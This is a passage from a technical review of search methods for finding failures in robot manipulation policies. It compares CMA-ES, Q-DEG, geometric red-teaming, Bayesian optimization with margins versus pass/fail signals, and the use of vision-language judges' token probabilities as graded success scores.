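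More rollouts per scene would also separate tied scenes, and they don't have to be spread evenly. Martin and Collins (2026), in *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, predict which candidates will be hard to rank and spend more measurement time on those. In four simulated problems, their method converged 24% to 65% faster than CMA-ES with the best fixed measurement time. They designed it for problems such as tuning an exoskeleton, but a failure search could similarly repeat rollouts mainly in scenes near the elite cut-off.

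Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two simpler searches. One sampled scenes at random from a fixed distribution around the defaults, and the other used CMA-ES to maximize the failure rate alone. They counted scenes in which the policy failed at least once and succeeded at least once. Random sampling found few failures in the two stronger policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Plain CMA-ES generally found about as many mixed-outcome scenes as Q-DEG, though it found fewer on π0.5, the policy that was hardest to make fail. Its scenes clustered around a few layouts, while Q-DEG's looked more varied for every policy.

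They then ran the original policies again on a held-out fifth of each search's scenes. The table gives the success rates.

| Policy | Default tasks | Random scenes | Plain CMA-ES scenes | Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |

Q-DEG's scenes were the hardest for π0.5 but the easiest for π0-FAST, so aiming for variety didn't consistently produce harder scenes. Every set probably includes some scenes with low failure rates, because one failure in four rollouts is enough for a scene to count. A scene with a true failure rate of 5% meets that threshold 19% of the time.

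The varied failures were useful for training. Fine-tuning π0.5 on its own successes in Q-DEG's scenes raised its success rate on held-out Q-DEG scenes from 38.0% to 81.8%, but lowered its success rate on the default tasks by 2.8 percentage points. Fine-tuning on plain CMA-ES's scenes instead raised the success rate on the held-out Q-DEG scenes to 70.5%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failure signal, because Q-DEG's thresholds both break ties and reward variety, and Q-DEG also restarts from archived scenes. Any of these could explain its advantage on π0.5. Plain CMA-ES did well on the other two policies even though its failure-rate score could take only a few values, which suggests that coarse scores are tolerable when failures are common. An experiment to measure what a margin adds would have to change only the score and keep the optimizer, starting point and number of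 rollouts the same.

### Geometric Red-Teaming: changing the object's shape

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches over the shape of the object instead of the scene. Its optimizer moves a few "handle points" on a 3D model and lets the rest of the surface deform smoothly. In each of ten rounds it tests ten shapes, copies the ones on which the policy does worst and changes half of the handle points at random. The random changes have a fixed size, so the search avoids the early narrowing in the mug example.

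The objective depends on the task. For grasping objects and inserting a USB plug, each trial returns only success or failure, and the optimizer minimizes the success rate over 64 or 128 trials. For opening a drawer, it minimizes the average distance the drawer opens, which is a graded signal. The tasks and policies also differ, so the results can't show which signal works better.

The success rate can guide the search largely because it is computed from many trials. With 64 trials, it has 65 possible values and a standard error of about 6 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, compared with 25 points for four trials. The search required 6,400 simulated grasps per object. This was practical because the simulator ran 64 grasps in parallel on one graphics card, and a search took between half an hour and four hours. The object's position and angle also varied between trials.

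The grasping search used 22 household objects that the policy grasped at least 25% of the time before deformation. On average, the search reduced the success rate by 76.3% of its original value, while random deformations of the same handle points reduced it by 65.1%. Both figures use the worst shape found, which exaggerates the drop. If 100 shapes all had a true success rate of 50%, the lowest of 100 estimates from 64 trials each would be about 34%.

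Tests on real robots indicate that the failures were not due to noise alone. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two of the deformed USB plugs and had a robot try to insert each 40 times. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts with one plug and 55% with the other, compared with 90% for the original shape. Deforming a mustard bottle reduced grasping success from 80% to 30%, and deforming a screwdriver reduced it from 90% to 35%.

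## Bayesian optimization under each signal

The cross-entropy method uses only the order of the scores in a batch. Bayesian optimization also uses their size, because it fits a model that predicts the score under conditions the search hasn't tried. The model's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of score it is fitted to.

### From past margins to the next rollout

A Gaussian process assumes that similar conditions give similar margins. A function called the kernel sets how similar. A common choice is

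*k*(*x*, *x′*) = σ² exp(−(*x* − *x′*)² / 2ℓ²)

where σ is the typical distance of a margin from the average, and ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which margins stay similar. With several search parameters, each can have its own length scale. Software usually fits these values to the results.

The predicted margin *m* and uncertainty *s* at an untried condition *x* are then

*m*(*x*) = *m*₀ + **k**ᵀ(**K** + *v***I**)⁻¹(**y** − *m*₀)

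*s*(*x*)² = σ² − **k**ᵀ(**K** + *v***I**)⁻¹**k**

Here *m*₀ is the margin expected before any rollouts, **y** lists the observed margins, **K** holds the kernel value for every pair of tried conditions, and **k** holds the kernel values between *x* and each tried condition. **I** is the identity matrix, and *v* is the variance of the noise in one result. The prediction is *m*₀ plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed margins and *m*₀. The second formula doesn't include **y**, so with a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends only on which conditions have been tried.

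In this example, the mug starts *x* cm to the left of its usual spot, and the rollout's margin is 3.72 − *x* cm. The search may choose any *x* from −4 to 4. The model has *m*₀ = 3 cm, σ = ℓ = 2 cm and no noise. Rollouts at *x* = 0 and *x* = 2 have given margins of 3.72 cm and 1.72 cm.

| Start *x* | Predicted margin *m* | Uncertainty *s* | *m* − 2*s* | Estimated chance of failure | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
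| −4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | −0.7 | 5% | 7.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 | practically 0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 4% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | −1.3 | 13% | −0.3 |

An acquisition rule uses these predictions to choose the next point to test. One of the simplest, the lower confidence bound, picks the point where *m* − β*s* is lowest, and a larger β makes it explore more. With β = 2 it picks *x* = 4, and the third rollout fails. With β = 0 it would pick a point near *x* = 3, where the robot passes.

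Other rules use the same two numbers differently. Expected improvement picks the rollout that is expected to reduce the lowest margin found so far by the most. Entropy search picks the rollout that is expected to give the most information about where the lowest margin lies. A falsifier can also choose rollouts by the estimated chance that the margin is below zero.

### Kinks and jumps

The example works because the margin changes smoothly. Kinks from "and" and "or" are harder to model because the margin may vary slowly on one side and quickly on the other, so no single length scale fits both.

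Contact can cause a jump in the margin, which is worse. Suppose the arm clips the post at 3.72 cm and knocks the mug to the floor, so the margin drops by 30 cm between *x* = 3.7 and *x* = 3.8. With the kernel above, margins at points 0.1 cm apart typically differ by about 0.1 cm, so the drop is about 300 times the expected difference. If the software shortens the length scale to fit the jump, past results become less useful for predicting the margin at untried conditions everywhere else.

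A rougher kernel helps somewhat. Moss and colleagues used one proportional to exp(−distance/ℓ), which allows more variation between nearby points. With the values above, the expected difference over the same step is about 0.6 cm. But no kernel can predict a sudden drop in the margin if the earlier runs show no sign of it. In Eddeland and colleagues' two-input test, the margin rises until just before the failing corner, so a Gaussian process fitted to passing runs would tend to predict high margins near the failures.

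### One model for each part of a rule

Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, handled kinks by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each part of a rule. Each model gives the probability that its part holds. For a rule "P and Q", the method multiplies the two probabilities, which treats the parts as independent, and subtracts the product from 1 to get the probability of failure. It spreads candidate inputs evenly over the search space and picks one at random, favouring those with a high estimated chance of failure.

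One test used an artificial rule with two parts, one smooth and the other with narrow dips below zero. With a single Gaussian process fitted to the minimum of the two parts, the search took 55 evaluations on average to find a failure, because it kept sampling a smooth region where the margin was low but positive. With a separate model for each part, it took 17.

They also ran 50 searches per rule on the automatic transmission benchmark. The table compares their method with a Gaussian process that uses a confidence-bound rule, and with the best of three optimizers in the S-TaLiRo toolbox. It gives the average number of simulations needed to break each rule.

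| Rule | Separate models | Confidence bound | Best of S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 160 km/h and engine at most 4,500 rpm for 30 s | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| If the engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm for 30 s, speed is at most 75 km/h for the first 10 s | 3.2 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| The same, with 4,000 rpm | 8.5 | 13.6 | 43.1 |

On the first rule, the best S-TaLiRo optimizer was uniform random sampling, so there was little for a model to improve. On the third, the separate models needed a fifth as many simulations as S-TaLiRo but took 9.1 seconds instead of 4.9, because fitting them took longer than running the simulator. The fitting time wouldn't matter for a robot policy that needs 25 seconds per rollout. Part of the advantage over S-TaLiRo may come from the inputs, since Silvetti's method started with constant throttle and brake signals and gradually added detail.

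Separate models can also help the search avoid rollouts that pass trivially. For example, a rule that limits speed only when the engine is at or below 3,000 rpm passes trivially whenever the engine is above that. Of the inputs chosen by a modified version, 87% met the rule's condition, compared with 43% for the confidence-bound search. A roboticist could similarly favour scenes where the robot is likely to pick up the mug.

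Mathesen and colleagues later combined one model per requirement with expected improvement. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) reports that their method always did at least as well as a similar search that used only the minimum. A 2025 competition entry, described in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses Bayesian optimization to search for violations of all of a model's requirements at once and exploits the dependencies between them.

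### Local models and cheaper simulators

Another option is to model only a small area at a time, which is less likely to contain a jump. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, found that local models significantly improved results on difficult benchmark problems. They used TuRBO, an existing method that searches inside "trust regions" that grow after successful steps and shrink after unsuccessful ones. They also tested πBO, which multiplies the acquisition score by an engineer's guess about where failures lie and reduces the guess's influence as results come in. The guess helped most when few evaluations were allowed.

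In 2024, Shahrooei and colleagues reduced the cost of each simulation instead. They fitted a Gaussian process to STL margins from cheap and expensive versions of a simulator, assuming that

expensive margin = η × cheap margin + gap

where η is a constant and a second Gaussian process models the gap. Each step picks the condition and simulator that promise the most information per unit of cost. In the cart-pole task, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and the expensive simulator counted as about 21 times as costly as the cheapest one. The search varied six quantities, including the pole's mass and length.

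Shahrooei and colleagues tested five tasks with 200 search steps each: cart-pole, a lunar lander and three driving scenarios. Compared with Bayesian optimization on the high-fidelity simulator alone, the computation per confirmed failure fell by 2.7% to 70%, depending on the task and on whether they used two or three simulators. But in every task except the lunar lander, the high-fidelity simulator alone produced more confirmed failures in the same number of steps. The savings came from simulations that needed less computation rather than from a better choice of conditions. TuRBO found the most failures in three tasks. Shahrooei and colleagues list as a limitation that margins "are not continuous functions".

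Neither this study nor Silvetti's included a pass/fail search, so the two studies show how to use a margin well but not how many rollouts it saves compared with pass/fail.

In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 papers that applied Bayesian optimization to physical systems. They recommend it when each trial is expensive and noisy, and note that controller tuning typically involves fewer than ten parameters. Models based on decision trees work better when there are many parameters, or when some parameters, such as object type, have no natural order.

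Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, used graded scores from real robots, for example from 0 for complete failure to 10 for full success. The search chose the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. They collected 2,331 real trials across three tasks. With a limit of 100 trials, choosing the most informative conditions typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing. They aimed to predict performance over the whole range of conditions, so this result doesn't show how quickly the method finds a first failure.

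### What pass/fail results add

Now suppose the mug search receives only pass/fail results, and the rollouts at *x* = 0 and *x* = 2 both pass. These identical results give no reason to go right instead of left. A search that picks the most uncertain point next tries *x* = −4, at the opposite end from the failures, and that rollout passes too. The most uncertain point is then *x* = 4, where the robot fails on the fourth rollout, one later than with the margin.

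The loss is this small because the range has only two ends. A search space with ten parameters has 1,024 corners, and one with 25 has about 34 million. Exploring wherever the model is uncertain spreads the rollouts out, but it doesn't identify which corner is dangerous.

Information theory gives a limit on what each result can add. If a rollout has a 1% chance of failing, its outcome carries on average

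−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

When a test has a 1% chance of failure, a pass carries only 0.014 bits of information because it was expected, while a failure carries 6.6 bits. At a 50% chance of failure, either result carries one bit, about 12 times the average for the 1% case. Some of that bit may be noise if repeated rollouts of the same test disagree.

After the first failure, the search can find such evenly balanced outcomes. In the mug example, the boundary is now known to lie between the pass at 2 cm and the failure at 4 cm. The next two rollouts, at 3 cm and 3.5 cm, pass, and a third at 3.75 cm fails. These three rollouts narrow the range containing the boundary from 2 cm to 0.25 cm without any margin measurements.

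### Bayesian Safety Validation

Moss and colleagues built Bayesian Safety Validation mainly for systems that return only pass or fail. A Gaussian process predicts values of any size, so it has to be adapted to pass/fail results. *Decentralized Gaussian Process Classification and an Application in Subsea Robotics* (2025) describes the standard approach, which models a hidden function and converts its values to probabilities. The updated model is then no longer Gaussian, so the formulas above don't apply directly.

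Moss and colleagues took a shortcut. They label a failure 1 and a pass 0, move the labels slightly inward to 1 − ε and ε, and take the logit, or log-odds:

*z* = ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) / *c*

where *y* is the adjusted label and *c* sets the steepness of the curve that turns *z* back into a probability. With ε = 0.01 and *c* = 1, a failure becomes +4.6 and a pass becomes −4.6. They then fit an ordinary Gaussian process to these values and convert its predictions back. The starting value of *z* is 0, so an unexplored condition has a predicted failure probability of 50%.

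The shortcut treats one failure as a measurement of a failure probability close to 1. This is reasonable when repeated rollouts give the same result, but overconfident for a policy that fails only some of the time.

In each round, the method chooses three conditions, each by a different rule. Here *f*(*x*) is the predicted failure probability, *s*(*x*) is the uncertainty and *p*(*x*) describes how often the condition occurs in operation.

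- **Uncertainty:** choose the highest *s*(*x*), giving extra weight to common conditions.
- **Boundary:** choose the highest *f*(*x*)(1 − *f*(*x*)) + 0.1*s*(*x*), with the same extra weight. The product peaks at *f* = 0.5, where the model puts the boundary.
- **Predicted failure region:** take the conditions where *f* plus a multiple of *s* is at least 0.5, and draw one at random, favouring common conditions.

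The extra weight in the first two rules fades over time, so the search eventually covers rare conditions too. When the search ends, the method estimates the failure probability from the model. For deterministic systems, it checks the model's predictions on a grid of 250,000 points, far too many to simulate, and adds up the share of *p* in the predicted failure region.

### Test problems and the runway detector

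The tests used three artificial problems, each with two inputs and a known failure probability. "Representative" has a failure region shaped like the runway detector's, "Squares" has two separate square regions, and "Mixture" has three smooth ones. Each search used 999 evaluations. The comparison below is with the same Gaussian process fitted to uniform random samples. Error is the difference between the estimated and true failure probabilities, divided by the true probability.

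| Problem | Failures in uniform samples | Failures found by the method | Error with uniform samples | Error with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 34% | 59% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Squares | 5% | 48% | 17% | 0.7% |
| Mixture | 6% | 46% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

On Mixture, a regular grid of samples did nearly as well, with an error of 0.3%.

Finding a first failure was easy in all three problems. Even on Squares, uniform sampling would take about 19 evaluations on average. But sampling from *p* gave no estimate for Representative within 252,500 evaluations. Failures there are very rare in operation, though they fill a third of the search space. A pass/fail search can find such failures by looking beyond common conditions, but a failure region that covers a tiny part of the search space is much harder to find.

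An experiment on Squares with 90 evaluations shows why the method needs all three rules. Sampling only the predicted failure region produced the most failures, 71% of evaluations, but the estimated probability was off by 22%. Refining only the boundary gave an error of 94%, because the search tended to concentrate on one failure region. With all three rules, 30% of evaluations failed and the error was 3.6%. Sampling by uncertainty alone gave an error of 4.4%, but only 4% of evaluations failed.

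For the runway detector, the search covered approach angles of 1 to 7 degrees and distances of 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The method found 571 failures in 999 simulations, whereas sampling ordinary approaches would find about six on average. It estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, and the estimate settled after just over 400 simulations. The true probability is unknown, so these results don't show whether the estimate is accurate.

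The method also worked when outcomes were random. In a simulated navigation task with one input, about 9% of the method's trials failed, compared with 0.041% of trials sampled from normal operation.

### Failure probabilities instead of pass/fail

Moss and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a version of Mixture that returns a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 or more counting as a failure. After 999 evaluations, the estimated failure probability was off by 1.2%, and 53.6% of the evaluations had found failures. The model classified 99.98% of the input space correctly.

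This run doesn't measure a gain over pass/fail, because no pass/fail run used the same *p*. The pass/fail version of Mixture used a *p* concentrated around a few points, while this run treated all inputs as equally common. The pass/fail version had a smaller error, 0.1%, but the difference could come from the signal or from *p*.

The number was also a transformed margin. Mixture computes a quantity *G* from the two inputs and fails when *G* is at most 15. The new version applies a logistic function to 15 − *G* to get a value between 0 and 1. The algorithm then takes the logit, which reverses that step, so the Gaussian process receives 15 − *G*, apart from the small ε adjustment. This input is smooth and noise-free, and it crosses zero exactly where failure begins. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the algorithm would perform with noisier probabilities, such as a vision-language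 judge's confidence.

### ROBOGATE: mapping a boundary in eight dimensions

*ROBOGATE* used pass/fail results to map where a scripted pick-and-place controller starts to fail. For one arm, the search varied eight parameters: friction, the object's mass, size, shape and centre of mass, its placement, the number of obstacles and the error in the arm's joint positions. The search used simple binning instead of a Gaussian process, partly because binning works better in eight dimensions. The number of rollouts would also have made a Gaussian process slow to fit, since an exact one takes about 1,000 times as long to fit to 10,000 results as to 1,000.

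The first stage ran 10,000 evenly spread rollouts. The software then divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and kept the range covered by bins with success rates of 30% to 70%. The second stage ran another 10,000 rollouts inside the combined ranges and reserved 30% of them for heavy, slippery objects.

The success rate rose from 33.3% in the first stage to 63.9% in the second. But only 31.1% of the second stage's rollouts landed in the 30–70% zone, fewer than the roughly 40% expected from sampling the narrowed ranges evenly. One likely reason is that binning treats the parameters separately, while the boundary depends on combinations of them. For friction μ and mass *m* in kilograms, *ROBOGATE* fitted the 50% boundary as

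μ = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*).

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43 to succeed half the time, and a 1 kg object needs about 0.82. The paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match its equation. A rectangular set of ranges can't closely follow a curve like this.

The extra rollouts improved the failure predictions slightly. The chance that the model rated a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success rose from 75.4% to 78.0%. But the model trained with the extra rollouts had twice as much data, so the improvement may have little to do with where those rollouts were. *ROBOGATE* also gives 75.4% for 20,000 evenly spread rollouts, but it lists no such experiment for this arm.

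This boundary search wasn't run on VLA policies. *ROBOGATE* tested seven VLA models on 68 fixed scenarios, and every model failed every time, while the scripted controller always succeeded. One of the models, a version of GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of attempts on LIBERO tasks in a different simulator. With no successes, pass/fail results give no boundary to refine. A margin such as the gripper's distance from the object might still show which scenes bring the policy closer to success.

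### When pass/fail is enough

Pass/fail works well with Bayesian optimization when there are few parameters, the failure region isn't tiny, and the goal is to map the boundary. Bayesian Safety Validation met these conditions in its main experiments, which had two inputs and, in the artificial problems, failure regions that covered at least about 5% of the search space. If the region covers only a millionth of the space, the search uses most of its tests to find the first failure, and a margin that shrinks toward the region could make nearly all of those tests unnecessary.

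Even after the first failure is found, each added parameter makes the boundary between passing and failing harder to map. If the engineer divides each parameter's range into ten, a flat boundary crosses about 10 of the 100 cells in two dimensions, and about 10 million of the 100 million cells in eight. No search can test them all, so the engineer has to either use a model with a simple boundary shape, as *ROBOGATE* did, or concentrate on the conditions that matter most in operation.

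An engineer who only wants more failures doesn't need to find the whole boundary. Kanwal and colleagues' search on GR00T N1.6 worked with only pass/fail labels, though the policy already failed in more than a third of the scenes a baseline method chose. Pass/fail labels aren't enough to find the most severe failure, because every failure gets the same score.

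## Reading a graded score from a vision-language judge

A vision-language judge usually answers in one word, which on its own would be another pass/fail signal. But the model computes a probability for every possible word before it outputs one, and these probabilities provide a finer score.

### From an answer to a number

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score *z* for every token it knows, and converts the scores into probabilities:

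*p*(token) = exp(*z* of that token) / Σ exp(*z*)

The sum runs over all tokens. If the prompt asks for "true" when the robot succeeded and "false" when it didn't, an engineer can read three numbers at the answer's position.

| Readout | Formula |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | ln *p*(true) |
| Log-odds | *L* = ln *p*(true) − ln *p*(false) = *z*(true) − *z*(false) |
| Temperature-scaled probability | *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*L*/*T*)) |

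Computing the log-odds takes only two raw scores because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. A larger temperature *T* pulls the probability towards 0.5.

Suppose a judge gave the four mug rollouts the invented log-odds below. The other columns assume that *T* is 1 and that the probabilities of "true" and "false" sum to 1.

| Rollout | Log-odds | Probability of success | Log-probability of success |
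|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |
| B | 6 | 0.9975 | −0.0025 |
| C | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| D | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |

A and B are as far apart in log-odds as B and C, but the probabilities of A and B differ by only 0.002, and software that rounds to two decimals would print 1.00 for both. Log-odds spread out scores near both 0 and 1, whereas the logarithm of the probability spreads out only those near 0.

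Changing the temperature divides every log-odds value by the same number, so it never changes the order of the rollouts. The temperature matters when someone reads the result as a probability or compares it with a fixed threshold.

### A written score

Engineers can also ask the judge for a numerical score. In *OSCAR*, GPT-5 gave a progress score alongside its success flag. The flag was correct on 78 of 100 clips, including 45 of the 50 failures (specificity 0.90) and 33 of the 50 successes (recall 0.66). This judge was too strict, since it rejected about a third of the successful attempts.

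This kind of error is bad for a falsifier. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 rollouts and the judge makes errors at the same rates. The judge would flag 45 of the real failures along with 323 successes, so 88% of the reported failures would be false. The test also covered only the flag. Nobody compared the progress scores with human ratings, so the 78% doesn't show that a rollout scored 70 is better than one scored 60.

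Some models are poor at writing numbers even when they can follow the video. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) compared written scores with token probabilities from the same open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The written scores came from GVL, an existing method that shuffles a video's frames and asks the model to write a completion percentage for each. On 497 successful robot episodes, the rank correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames was 0.316 for the written percentages and 0.942 for the token probabilities. On another collection of robot data, however, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with written percentages (0.572) than with token probabilities (0.430).

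### TOPReward's token probability

TOPReward gives the model a video with the statement that it shows a robot trajectory completing the given task, and prompts the model to decide whether the statement is true. The score is the log-probability of the token "True". To follow a task over time, the method scores several prefixes of the video, which all begin at the start and end at successively later points. Each prefix requires a separate run of the model.

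For plots, Chen and colleagues rescale each episode's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Comparing rollouts requires the raw scores, because after rescaling even a hopeless attempt gets a 1 at its best moment.

A score that rose with the length of the video would also correlate highly with time. A control experiment tested for this by pairing 150 successful videos with the right instruction and then with instructions from other tasks. The mean score was −1.68 for the right instruction and −5.04 for the wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The instruction therefore has a large effect on the score, but 19% is far too low for videos that all show successes, so the raw score is useful for comparisons and not as a probability of success.

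Telling a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task is harder than spotting the wrong task. The test for this used 150 successful and 129 failed episodes and measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TOPReward reached 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

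Those results come from a more elaborate score than the log-probability of "True". Its first part is the average log-odds of "True" against "False" over the last three prefixes, minus the average over the first three. Its second part is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" when the model is shown the full video and asked directly about success. The method standardizes each part over the test episodes, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then adds the two.

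The subtraction in the first part removes initial differences between scenes. It also gives the same value to a video whose log-odds rise from −5 to 1 as to one whose log-odds rise from −2 to 4. Because the standardization uses the whole set of episodes, a search that scores one rollout at a time would have to take the means and standard deviations from earlier rollouts.

### Moving the threshold

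Engineers who can see the probability a judge assigns to "yes" can correct for a judge that is too generous or too strict. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a judge to select successful rollouts from a learned simulator as training data for a VLA policy. They found that the judge's yes-or-no answers let through too many failures, so they accepted a rollout only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. The table compares both methods with human labels on 40 rollouts.

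| Human label | Plain answer: success | Plain answer: failure | Above 0.8: success | 0.8 or below: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The threshold cut false successes from 8 to 2 but also rejected five more real successes, so the number of correct judgments rose only from 25 to 26. The trade-off still suited Guo and colleagues, because a failure in the training data does more harm than a missing success.

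For a falsifier, however, the same change raises the number of real failures caught from 10 to 16 out of 18, but it also raises the number of reported failures from 17 to 28. About four in ten reports are false both before and after the change. These figures are rough because they come from only 40 rollouts.

GPT-5 was too strict in one test and the smaller Qwen model was too generous in the other, so no single threshold suits every judge. An engineer has to choose the threshold for each judge and task, using labelled rollouts.

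### RoboJev's calibrated probability

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. Among rollouts that get a score of 0.7, about 70% should be successes. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, released a judge with 27 billion parameters designed to give such a number. It receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. It then scores the tokens "true" and "false" using

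*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*L* + *b*₁ − *b*₀)/*T*))

where *b*₁ and *b*₀ are small corrections for the two tokens. In the released model they shift the log-odds by about 0.0002, which is negligible. The temperature is 0.9, chosen because it made the actual outcomes of a set of validation episodes most probable. It raises C's probability in the mug example from 0.982 to 0.988.

The calibration error in the table is calculated over ten groups of episodes, sorted by predicted probability. It is the average gap between a group's mean prediction and its actual success rate, with larger groups counting for more. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures.

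| Test episodes | Number | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a robot arm in the training data | 268 | 95.2% (balanced) | 0.993 | 0.032 |
| Labs and robots outside the training data | 459 | 78.2% (balanced) | 0.890 | 0.148 |
| Community videos with a clear outcome | 135 | 93.3% | 0.984 | 0.027 |

The calibration therefore didn't carry over to new labs and robots, where the judge often gave probabilities below the actual success rate. An engineer with some labelled rollouts could refit the temperature and the corrections. Refitting can't improve the ROC-AUC, because it leaves the order of the rollouts unchanged.

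Training on 52,598 robot episodes didn't help in new settings either. On the same images, RoboJev's base model had a slightly higher ROC-AUC there than RoboJev did, at 0.900. General-purpose models also did about as well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which saw only four frames and wrote its probability as text, had a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on the SO-101 episodes and 77.8% on the new labs and robots.

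The community result leaves out the hard cases. Chen excluded 65 of the 200 videos because the person labelling them couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded.

RoboJev is fast enough for this search, taking about 0.26 seconds per rollout on one Nvidia H100 GPU, compared with roughly 25 seconds to run a LIBERO episode.

### Trained progress and reward models

Another approach is to add an output to the model that returns a score directly. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds three small networks, called heads, to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One estimates progress at each frame, another whether the robot has succeeded yet, and the third which of two videos shows the better attempt. The training data has more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people.

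For expert demonstrations, the progress label at frame *t* of *T* is simply *t*/*T*, so a robot halfway through the video counts as half finished. The progress head divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, gives each bin a probability *q*ᵢ and returns the average of the bin centres *c*ᵢ:

progress = Σ *c*ᵢ*q*ᵢ

A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the task is half done or that the model puts half the probability on "just started" and half on "finished".

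Failed attempts have no natural progress label, because the robot may advance and then undo its work. Liang and colleagues instead use failed attempts in comparisons, training the model to rank a success above a failure at the same task. They also play parts of successful videos backwards and label those frames with falling progress.

The comparisons made a large difference on robots and scenes from outside the training data. With progress labels alone, successful videos ended with scores only 0.08 higher than failed ones. Adding comparisons raised the gap to 0.24, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.32.

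*RoboReward* (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to return a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The larger model was the most accurate of 22 on a benchmark with human-checked labels, ahead of much bigger general-purpose models. The accuracy of those general-purpose models varied widely between robots and scenes. With only five possible scores, many attempts tie. Liang and colleagues also found that the model often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. When they used it to train a policy on a real robot, success rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% using Robometer.

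Comparisons between these judges depend heavily on who runs them. Liang and colleagues found a correlation between score and time of 0.92 to 0.94 for Robometer and 0.40 to 0.42 for TOPReward. Chen and colleagues found 0.858 for Robometer and 0.942 for TOPReward. The two groups used different videos and correlation formulas, but both ran TOPReward on Qwen3-VL-8B, and the gap between 0.94 and about 0.4 is hard to attribute to the formula alone.

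### What disturbs the number

One possible cause is the prompt's format. Chat models normally receive text wrapped in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. When Chen and colleagues added such a template to TOPReward's prompt, the average correlation over three sets of robot videos fell from 0.945 to 0.500 with Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 0.652 to 0.523 with another open model, Molmo2-8B. On videos of one two-armed robot, the correlation fell from 0.947 to 0.269. Gemini's interface requires a template, which may be why its token probabilities did worse than its written percentages.

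The score also depends on the answer token. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed videos. They also tried scoring the probability of the whole instruction, which worked less well. They suspect that the model gives a high probability to any object it can see, so for "peel the apple" the word "apple" scores well whether or not the robot has peeled it. Many models also treat "True" and "true" as different tokens, so a script that reads the wrong one gets a different number. RoboJev's release includes the exact token identifiers for this reason. Rewording the instruction is also known to change such scores, but Chen and colleagues did not test RoboJev for this.

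A judge can only score what its video frames show. A camera on the robot's wrist may lose sight of the object or its target, and the video may end before the outcome is clear. RoboJev's ROC-AUC on new labs and robots dropped from 0.890 to 0.776 when it was given only the last frame from each camera. Even ten evenly spaced frames from a 20-second mug rollout would be 2.2 seconds apart, so the mug could tip past 30 degrees and recover between frames.

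Small distances are also hard to see in the images. RoboJev shrinks them so that the shorter side is 288 pixels. The mug rule depends on whether the mug is more than 2 cm inside the edge, which is about six pixels if the shorter side covers a metre of the scene. Chen and colleagues likewise expect noisy scores for tasks that need precise alignment or involve small objects.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on the source of the video. Wan and colleagues describe a test in which one judge was eight percentage points less accurate on videos from a learned simulator than on real recordings of the same tasks. The test's developers attributed the difference to visual flaws in the generated videos. A judge's accuracy on recordings of real robots may therefore not hold for the simulated rollouts in a search.

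Some interfaces don't return token probabilities. An engineer can instead ask for a written probability, as Chen did with the general-purpose models, or ask the judge the same question many times and count the answers. Counting answers is as coarse as averaging repeated pass/fail rollouts, and it adds nothing if every answer is "success". Even when token probabilities are available, they can be close to 0 or 1 if the model writes out its reasoning first, because it computes them after the reasoning has reached a conclusion.

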